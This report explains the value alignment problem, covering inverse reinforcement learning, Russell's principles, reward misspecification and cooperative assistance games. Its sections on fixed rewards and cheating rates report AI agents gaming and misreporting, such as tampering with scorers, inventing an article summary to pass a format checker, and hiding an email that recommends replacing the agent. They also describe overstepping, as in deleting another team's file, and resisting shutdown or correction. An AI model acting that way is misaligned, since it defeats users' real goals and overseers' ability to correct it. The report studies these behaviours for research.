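# The value alignment problem: learning another agent's preferences while acting on them

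## What the value alignment problem asks

The value alignment problem is the problem of how one agent can act well for another when it cannot observe the other's preferences directly. In most of the literature, the first agent is a robot or computer program and the second is a human. The machine has only indirect evidence of the human's preferences, from what the human says, chooses or stops, and it usually has to start acting long before that evidence is complete.

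In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody can step in once they have started. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine needs to be certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" rather than "a colorful imitation of it". He traced the danger to communication, and expected poor results when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but one has told the other only part of it.

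Wiener advised being sure of the purpose first, but much later work starts from the view that designers seldom can be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine should instead treat the human's objective as something it has yet to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formalizes this idea as a game in which the human and the machine receive the same reward, the human's, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The papers write H for the human and R for the robot, which this report calls the person and the assistant.

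The phrase "value alignment" can also refer to the broader project of giving AI good values. This report asks the narrower question of how an assistant can find out what a particular person prefers, and serve it. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels recounts objecting to Russell that people hold no single conception of the good life, and asking which values machines were supposed to align with. Russell answered that they knew nobody in the field who planned to put one universal set of values into a machine. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) explains that economists and AI researchers use "value" as a near-synonym for utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, pizza included. Russell therefore prefers the word "preferences". Ethics still matters to the narrower question, since somebody has to decide what happens when two people's preferences conflict, but much of the difficulty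 already appears with one person and one assistant.

### The basic terms, with coffee

Suppose an assistant makes a person's morning drink and can choose only coffee or tea. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for better ones. A coffee drinker's reward function might give coffee 1 and tea 0, and a tea drinker's would reverse those numbers. The assistant does not know which reward function is the person's. The reward parameter, written θ, identifies the right one, and here it has two possible values, "coffee" and "tea". In a realistic problem, θ might be a long list of weights on taste, cost, caffeine and other features. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. "Brew coffee every weekday" is a policy, and so is "brew whichever drink the person probably likes better".

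Before seeing any evidence, the assistant gives each value of θ a probability. These probabilities are its prior; say they are 50% each. The assistant then watches the person choose a drink from a menu. People sometimes make mistakes when choosing, so the assistant also needs a model of the person, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Suppose the assistant assumes that on four mornings out of five, the person picks the drink they prefer.

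On the first morning the person picks coffee. A coffee drinker would do that with probability 0.8 and a tea drinker with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(θ = coffee | person chose coffee) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second coffee raises the probability to about 0.94, and a tea on the third morning returns it to 0.8. These updated probabilities are the assistant's belief. At 0.8, brewing coffee has an expected reward of 0.8 and brewing tea 0.2, so an assistant that must pick one makes coffee.

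Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour in this way, assuming the behaviour is at least close to optimal. Ordinary planning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. According to Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, most Bayesian versions of IRL model the person as Boltzmann-rational. This means the person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action. The four-in-five assumption is a simple case of this model, since odds of four to one between drinks whose values differ by 1 correspond to a β of about 1.4.

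What a person doesn't do can also be evidence of their preferences. Russell imagines a robot that is unsure whether a traveller prefers aisle seats. The airline assigns a window seat, and the traveller accepts it without looking at the seat map, even though they are probably in no hurry. Someone who strongly preferred the aisle would have looked, so the robot shifts its belief towards the traveller being indifferent or preferring window seats.

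An assistant that copies behaviour without inferring the goal behind it can fail when conditions change. Russell's favourite example is model-helicopter aerobatics, where repeating an expert pilot's control movements works badly because conditions such as the wind never repeat exactly. Pieter Abbeel's algorithm instead learned what trajectory the pilot was aiming for, and flew it better than the pilot did. But behaviour never fully determines the goal, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many reward functions will generally fit the same observations. A person who takes coffee every morning may love the taste, need the caffeine, or be finishing a bag of beans before it goes stale, and an assistant deciding whether to buy decaf needs to know which. More data of the same kind will not help it. Hadfield-Menell makes the general point that an observer with enough data can learn how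 the physical world works, but can learn a goal only by assuming something about how goals lead to behaviour.

### Serving a preference without adopting it

An assistant that learns a person's reward function should use it to help that person rather than adopt it as its own. If the assistant infers that drinking coffee is rewarding and adopts that reward, it will try to drink coffee itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller example to Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview. A robot watches someone get up, wash their face and fetch a coffee. If it naively applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then naively optimises the result, it will wash its own face and go looking for coffee. A good assistant would have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

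Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this problem by giving the assistant one objective that never changes, which is to obtain reward for the person. What the assistant learns changes only its view of how to do that. In the kitchen example, the outcome "the person has coffee" scores 1, no matter who brews it.

The same distinction answers the common worry that machines that learn from people will pick up their vices. Russell describes an official who demands bribes because a meagre salary will not pay for the children's education. An assistant that imitated the official would learn to take bribes, but one that served the official's preferences would learn that the children's schooling matters a great deal and would look for ways to help that leave other people no worse off. This does not resolve every hard case. Some people actively want others to suffer, and understanding that preference correctly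 is no reason to satisfy it. Russell concedes that machines may need to treat such people differently.

### The economist's version of the problem

Economists have long studied the closely related principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the ideal remedy as a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice, people can rarely write one. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, at $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions for machines have gaps for many of the same reasons, including that designers cannot think of everything.

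The two problems differ in why the parties diverge. An employee has desires of their own and often knows things the employer does not, such as how costly the work is or how much effort went into it. Economists therefore look for payments that give the employee a reason to do what the employer wants. Under fairly special conditions, the employer can solve the problem by selling the employee the whole project for a lump sum and letting them keep what it earns. That offer would not motivate an assistant that has no use for the earnings.

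Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in the AI case comes entirely from missing information. The principal knows something that the agent does not, which is the reverse of the usual principal-agent problem. If anyone could write down the correct reward function, a programmer could install it and the problem would be solved. The work therefore shifts from designing incentives to communication and inference.

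This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the assistant's objective is the person's own reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when a machine's stated reward function differs from what people want, the machine and the people pursue different ends, and each may act against the other's. They regard wrongly stated rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, so the economist's conflict of interest can arise from the machine's design, even if the machine started with no desires of its own. The missing-information account is therefore best taken as a description of the task facing a well-built assistant, which a given AI system may or may not be.

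### Russell's three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out three principles for building such an assistant. Russell addresses them to researchers and developers, and does not intend them as laws for a machine to look up and obey:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is unsure what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from how they behave.

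"Preferences" has a very wide meaning here. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might go on to lead. Whatever would make them favour one over the other, however far in the future, counts as a preference. Because the machine's sole objective is to satisfy such preferences, it places no value on its own survival. It might still protect itself, but only for reasons such as its owner not wanting to pay for repairs.

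Uncertainty about its objective gives a machine a reason to ask people whether a plan is acceptable, and to treat their shouting at it to stop as evidence that it has misjudged what they want. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to do either.

Russell ties preferences to behaviour partly to give the word "preference" a definite meaning. He thinks it is probably meaningless to say that someone has a preference that would affect none of their choices, actual or hypothetical. He also expects the link between preferences and behaviour to cause the real complications, because people are imperfectly rational and their choices can misrepresent what they want. To simplify the first version of the theory, he assumes that a person's preferences are stable and postpones the question of how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

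### Three ways to build the assistant

An engineer building the kitchen assistant has three broad options, which differ in when the machine receives information about θ.

The engineer can fix the reward in advance, setting it to 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and have the assistant maximise the total. Russell calls this the standard model of AI. Nothing the person does afterwards can change the objective, so the assistant will keep pursuing it even if the engineer got it wrong.

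With reward learning, the assistant learns first and acts afterwards. It might watch a person's breakfasts for a fortnight, estimate their reward function, and then optimise that estimate. The engineer no longer has to know the person's tastes. But the assistant stops learning before it starts making drinks, so it cannot learn from the person's grimace when they dislike one.

An assistant can also keep learning while it acts. It makes coffee on the first morning, sees the person leave half the cup, and asks about tea on the second. The person can help by explaining what went wrong or showing the assistant where the spare beans are. Ordinary IRL cannot account for such help because it assumes that the person does the task as if nobody were watching.

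Whether an assistant can keep learning affects how it should act. If it believes "coffee" with probability 0.8 and can never learn more, it should behave exactly as if it had a fixed reward function worth 0.8 for coffee and 0.2 for tea. Russell acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that one can always average out an uncertainty that nothing will ever resolve. The averaging is no longer valid once further evidence is possible. If the assistant can ask "coffee or tea?" and get a truthful answer, it will make the right drink every time, for a reward of 1 minus the penalty for interrupting. A fixed average over the two drinks doesn't account for the option of asking.

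Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing that an assistant that learns people's preferences while acting on them can satisfy those preferences better than traditional reward learning. They also describe why such an assistant is hard to design. The person and the assistant share an objective, but they have unequal information and begin without a common language. Each of the person's actions both earns reward and signals what they want, and the action that earns the most may not be the one the assistant learns most from. The two can therefore fail to coordinate even though their interests coincide completely.

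## What happens when the reward function is fixed in advance

An assistant that takes its reward function as final has nothing left to learn about what the person wants. In the coffee example, its prior gives "coffee" probability 1 and "tea" probability 0. If the person then picks tea, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = coffee | person chose tea) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8) = 1

If the person chose tea on a hundred more mornings, the assistant would still assign probability 1 to their preferring coffee, because it treats each choice of tea as a mistake. It also has no reason to ask whether they want coffee or tea. The value of information is how much an observation raises the expected payoff of the best available decision, and no answer to that question could change the assistant's decision. It might still ask where the beans are, since that helps it make coffee.

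A fixed reward function also gives the assistant a reason to resist correction. If the person reaches for the plug, the assistant learns nothing about θ and stands to lose the reward for the next cup, so it would score higher by preventing the interruption. A kitchen machine that cannot foresee being unplugged won't resist, but a more capable machine might. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that predicts its designer will rewrite its reward function could withhold information to keep the original. They suggest that uncertainty about the reward may help, and a later section of this report works through the calculation for shutdown.

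The standard example of a badly chosen reward is a vacuum cleaner that earns points for picking up dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes it from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The robot ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. Suppose the room holds ten units of dirt. Cleaning once and stopping earns 10, while dumping the dirt and cleaning again earns another 10 every round, without limit. Dumping is the better policy under this reward, so the robot is working correctly. But the person wanted a clean floor, and wanted dirt picked up only as a means to that.

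*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple environment, that even a small reward for a means can make it optimal to ignore the true goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can reach the goal again. The reward function also mistakenly gives M/20 for each step the agent spends at a halfway point. If M is 100 and visits to the goal are a thousand steps apart, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the halfway point earns 5. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to stay at the halfway point forever.

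### A reward that leaves something out

A reward function can also fail because it leaves something out. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, without making an exception for food. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such omissions do real damage.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. The assistant receives a proxy for U that depends on only J of those attributes, where J < L. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or attention, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The assistant keeps increasing the proxy's value, and nobody revises the proxy.

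Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table applies these formulas to a system that starts with high diversity and well-being.

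| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so a designer who stopped testing early would conclude that the system works. After that, the true utility falls as the proxy keeps rising. Utility drops by nearly 2 points over the proxy's last 0.14-point gain.

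The loss stops there only because pushing diversity below zero frees no resources when the numbers are squared. In the general model, lowering any attribute frees some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the assistant could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score higher.

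The main theorem gives the condition under which this becomes disastrous. For every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, whatever optimisation algorithm the assistant uses, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, meaning that the more of an attribute the person already has, the less another unit of the resource adds.

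The conclusion fails if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. It can also fail without diminishing returns. For example, if two attributes trade one for one, both in resources and in utility, moving everything from one to the other leaves the person no worse off. The theorem covers only where optimisation ends up, so it does not establish how soon the harm starts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. The first is for the assistant to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to build because the assistant would have to leave alone a large number of things that nobody listed. The second is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the assistant off. If the assistant might waste resources, the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once. But if it sacrifices omitted attributes only when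 doing so raises the proxy, the person can keep choosing a proxy made of whatever currently matters most, and utility rises in small steps. The assistant must change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not obstruct the revisions, which an assistant that takes its current proxy as final has a reason to do.

### How often current systems exploit their tasks

People give today's AI agents, language models that can take actions such as running code, written tasks with automatic checks. These agents do not simply maximise a written reward function, but researchers can count how often an agent passes a check while defeating the check's purpose.

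In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

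OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models are uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large to be explained by this uncertainty. All these models faced the same scenarios, so the wording of the tasks cannot explain that gap either.

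How often models exploit their scoring also depends on the type of task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found models doing this in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks, but in over 30% of runs on research engineering. A single cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested somewhat older models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, an email assistant selects which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The study measured how much more often a model hid that message than a similar one about replacing a different product. In another setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, one of which has an empty description,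 and has information showing that the checker looks only at the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checker's code and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every leading model tested exploited its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Across four pairs of models compared before and after reasoning training, the exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170%. This training uses reinforcement learning to reward success on problems such as mathematics and code. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it.

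Agents may not learn much from seeing a cheat rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", although an agent trying to learn what its user wanted should have treated that label as strong evidence against the method.

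Measuring this requires an independent standard for what the task was meant to achieve. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. *SpecBench* (2026) lets coding agents see one set of tests and scores them on another, so the visible tests serve as the proxy and the hidden tests as the true objective. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model read each run and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

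### Why no text covers every case

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing better specifications can never remove every gap in a reward function because, as with contracts, only some of the gaps are oversights. Some contingencies are foreseeable but not worth the effort of thinking through and writing down. Some things that matter, such as whether a self-driving car is considerate to other drivers, are impossible to measure or describe precisely. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

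Rewarding only the measurable part of a job can make the rest worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary even though test scores are easy to measure. Paying for scores would draw teachers' effort away from teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a machine must work quickly but also do something that no reward captures, its designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed than to perfect it.

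People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps themselves. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that law and custom add implied terms to the agreement and that breaking the vase would bring a penalty or at least disapproval. A robot rewarded only for each box carried knocks the vase over.

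An engineer could add a rule against disturbing the surroundings, but that rule would also have gaps. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine must be able to work out what a community would condemn, and must treat that condemnation as a penalty. They regard this as a different research problem from learning one person's preferences, because norms belong to groups.

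Recent measurements suggest that a model can understand what its users want without giving it enough weight when it acts. According to *Every Model Cheats*, the models that METR caught exploiting their scoring showed awareness that their users would not have wanted this.

### What a written goal is good for

Written rewards are still useful. An engineer can read a reward function, test it and argue with colleagues about it, which is much harder to do with a belief a machine has formed over months of watching someone. Writing one also takes little effort, and for narrow tasks it is often good enough. A thermostat with a target temperature cannot trade away community well-being, because it has no way to affect it. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's safe case, in which the attributes omitted from the reward do not change.

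Engineers can also close loopholes one at a time. *Every Model Cheats* describes a benchmark in which making the test environment harder to exploit cut exploits by 87.7%. This approach helps most when engineers can predict where the loopholes will be.

A written goal is also strong evidence of what its author wants, and usually much more direct evidence than the author's everyday choices, but it is a mistake to treat it as a complete description.

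### Reading the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence about the intended one. Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and the method assumes they are more likely to write a reward if it would lead to the behaviour they want in those situations.

Let w be the written reward's weights on features such as terrain types, θ the true weights, and M the environment the designer had in mind. A route ξ has feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain that it crosses. The likelihood is

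P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β × E[θ · φ(ξ)])

where the average E is over the routes a robot would take in M if it followed w. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with the choice of a reward function in place of the choice of a drink. A larger β means a more reliable designer. In one approximation, the robot acts as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that w produces in M, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations the written reward is worth.

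In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, over dirt where possible and grass where necessary. Alice never thinks of lava, and the environment M contains none, but the robot later meets some. Suppose the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, the direct route crosses one square of lava, and a detour lowers the reward by 2 points. A robot that maximizes this reward will drive through the lava.

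A robot using inverse reward design infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write this one. Suppose it starts out considering lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. No route in M crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. All three candidates therefore give the written reward the same likelihood, and the robot still assigns each a probability of one third. It has learned a good deal about dirt and grass, and also that Alice's 0 for lava carries no information.

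Even with that knowledge, a robot that maximised expected reward would still drive through the lava, because the average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions from its belief and pick the route that does best in the worst case. The direct route could reduce its reward by 10 and the detour reduces it by 2, so the robot takes the detour.

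In simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which misled the literal robot. Working from the labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer the true reward and how uncertain that reward was. The designers were simulated too, so the experiments did not test how well the likelihood fits real people's mistakes.

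A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation. It found that this reduced designers' work and improved performance.

Someone still has to specify the set of rewards the robot considers possible, as in an assistance game. If nothing in that set is close to the true reward, the robot cannot infer it. The robot's caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold, because its belief does not distinguish gold from lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the remedy to be asking the designer, but the robot in their experiments could only plan around its uncertainty.

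## A formal model: the assistance game

In inverse reward design, the designer supplies evidence only once, by writing a reward. An assistance game instead has the person and the assistant act in the same world, round after round, for the whole task, and anything the person does can be evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

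One example is a small cooking task from Hadfield-Menell's thesis. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, the person and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The assistant does not know which meal the person wants, and the two cannot talk to each other.

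### The pieces of the game

| Piece | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many units of each ingredient are ready (0, 1 or 2), which makes 27 states |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the person and to the assistant | Prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The counts rise by whatever the two have prepared |
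| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | "Sandwich" and "soup" |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 for finishing the meal that θ names, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ | An empty counter, with each meal 50% likely |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.9, say |

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward function, but the subscripts R and H mark what belongs to the assistant and the person, respectively.

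The two action sets can differ, which is often why a person wants an assistant. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar kitchen in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

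θ affects the reward but not T. Slicing bread has the same result whatever the person wants to eat, so the assistant cannot learn about θ from how the world responds to its own actions. The starting state can be informative, however, because P₀ covers the state and θ jointly. If people who want soup tend to leave a pan on the stove, an assistant that sees a pan there should start with a higher probability of soup.

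### One round of play

Before the first round, chance picks a starting state and a value of θ according to P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ, which then stays the same throughout the game. Each round has four steps:

1. Both players see the current state.
2. They choose their actions at the same time. The person can take θ into account, and the assistant cannot.
3. Both receive the reward, and each sees what the other did.
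4. T determines the next state.

The assistant receives the reward but cannot use it as evidence, because in the 2016 definition its policy depends only on states and past actions. If its policy could also depend on past rewards, the assistant could make a sandwich and learn from the reward whether the person had wanted one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated version in which the assistant sees the reward after each round and θ can change between rounds.

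Other papers change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the person moves first and the assistant sees that move before responding. In Fisac and colleagues' 2017 version, the assistant moves first. All these versions assume that the person already knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and studies a robot helping someone who is still learning what they want.

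### The shared objective

Write π_H for the person's policy and π_R for the assistant's. The two players want to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

where the sum runs over rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor γᵗ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, finishing the right meal in the second round is worth 0.9, and finishing it in the third is worth 0.81.

The expectation E averages over all the random quantities, including θ, so the objective scores a pair of policies across all the people the prior allows for. Suppose one pair always finishes a sandwich in the second round but never makes soup. It scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A slower pair that finishes either meal in the third round scores 0.81, so it is better, even though anyone who wanted a sandwich would prefer the first pair.

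J also depends on both policies at once. An assistant's policy can be a best response to one person's way of cooking and a poor response to another's, so we can't identify the best assistant without specifying how the person behaves.

### How the assistant updates its belief

After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, b, θ)

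The last term is the person's policy, which gives the probability that a person with reward parameter θ would have taken action a_H in state s, given what the assistant believed at the time. The four-in-five assumption in the coffee example was a simple policy of this kind.

Suppose the counter is empty and the person prepares bread. One person might work as if alone, choosing at random among the ingredients the meal needs. They would start with bread half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup, so the assistant's probability of "sandwich" rises from 0.5 to

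(0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.6

Another person might always start with bread, whatever they are making, so the assistant learns nothing from seeing them do it, and its belief stays at 0.5. A third person knows the assistant is watching and would start with tomatoes if they wanted soup, since only soup needs them. If this person starts with bread, the assistant can be certain they want a sandwich.

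Although the three people did the same thing, the assistant should draw a different conclusion about each, because they would have acted differently from one another had they wanted soup. The assistant never saw what they would have done. Lazarski and Fisac therefore stress that how the belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, as well as on the action they took.

Even doing nothing can reveal what a person wants. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a robot initially believes that a person wants salad, but they want soup. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that assumes people act as if it already knew the recipe fails to work out that they want soup. A robot that expects people to choose informative actions reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

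### Reducing the game to one decision-maker

The person's best action can depend on what the assistant believes, and the assistant's belief depends on how it thinks the person chooses actions. The person might then need a belief about the assistant's belief, the assistant might need a belief about that one, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an optimal pair of policies can be found without working through these nested beliefs.

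They turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. The method, which they take from Nayyar and colleagues, introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. In each round the coordinator gives the assistant an action, and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. In the kitchen, the instructions might be:

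- Assistant: prepare meat.
- Person: prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup.

The person knows θ and follows the relevant half of the rule. The coordinator never observes θ but can infer it from the person's actions.

This loses nothing, because θ is the only private information in the game. The coordinator sees everything the assistant sees, so it can reproduce any policy the assistant could follow. The person also knows θ, but the rule already has an entry for each possible value of θ. The players can also carry out any of the coordinator's plans without an actual coordinator, since each can work out the instructions from what they both see.

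The coordinator's problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. In the kitchen example, that is 27 × 2 = 54. If the assistant also had private information, such as a camera feed the person could not see, the hidden state would have to include everything the camera had shown so far and would grow every round.

The reduced problem can still take a lot of computation to solve, as a later section explains. In the kitchen example, the coordinator chooses among 4 × 4² = 64 instructions each round. With ten recipes, it would have more than four million to choose from.

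### What the assistant needs to remember

A corollary is that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief and, for the person, θ. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it preserves everything in the history that matters for the decision. In the coffee example, the assistant reached a belief of 0.8 after one coffee, and again after two coffees and a tea. If nothing else differs, it can act the same way in both cases.

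The person's policy may also have to depend on the assistant's belief. Someone who wants soup has a reason to start with tomatoes while the assistant is unsure what they want, but not once it knows. The person can work out the assistant's belief because they know the prior and have seen the same actions.

The corollary applies to an optimal pair of policies, and real people may not follow theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction treats both players as if a designer could program them to follow one plan, which is impossible for the person. Several plans may also be equally good. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or blue button to request a red or blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, as long as both players use the same convention. The mathematics does not determine which convention a given person will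 use.

People's behaviour can also depend on more of the history than the belief captures. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied people building houses in the video game Minecraft. A model given a player's earlier actions predicted their next one better than a model given only the current state and the goal. This may be because earlier actions reveal how skilled a player is. An assistant working with such people may need to remember evidence about how they behave as well as what they want.

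### The hidden-goal model

The assistance game grew out of earlier work on assistants that infer a user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In one application, the assistant predicts which folder a computer user is looking for and offers shortcuts to it.

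This model has much in common with the assistance game. The person has a goal that the assistant cannot see, the two share a reward, and the assistant updates its belief with the same rule. Fern and colleagues also describe the problem as a POMDP whose states combine the state of the world with the goal. They picture the assistant as facing one of several ordinary planning problems, one per goal, without knowing which.

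The main difference is that Fern and colleagues include the person's policy in the definition of the problem, alongside the transition probabilities. The assistant treats the person as part of the environment and predicts their behaviour. The policy doesn't have to be good, and the assistant can estimate it from experience. But the model can't be used to work out what the person should do differently now that they have an assistant.

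Treating the person as a player lets us ask that question. Suppose the assistant prepares meat in the first round of the cooking task, while a person who wants soup and works as if alone prepares bread. The assistant now thinks a sandwich is somewhat more likely. The soup still needs two tomatoes, and if the assistant waits instead of preparing one, the meal takes three rounds. If the person starts with tomatoes instead, the assistant knows they want soup, and the two can finish it in the second round. This improvement is part of the solution to the assistance game, but the hidden-goal model can represent it only if someone has already written it into the person's policy.

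In practice, the two models are closer than this suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues define an assistance game, but fix a model of the person and train an assistant to be a best response to it. They call this problem an assistance POMDP. Because the person's behaviour is fixed, it is much like Fern and colleagues' problem, though with far more possible goals.

### What the designer still has to specify

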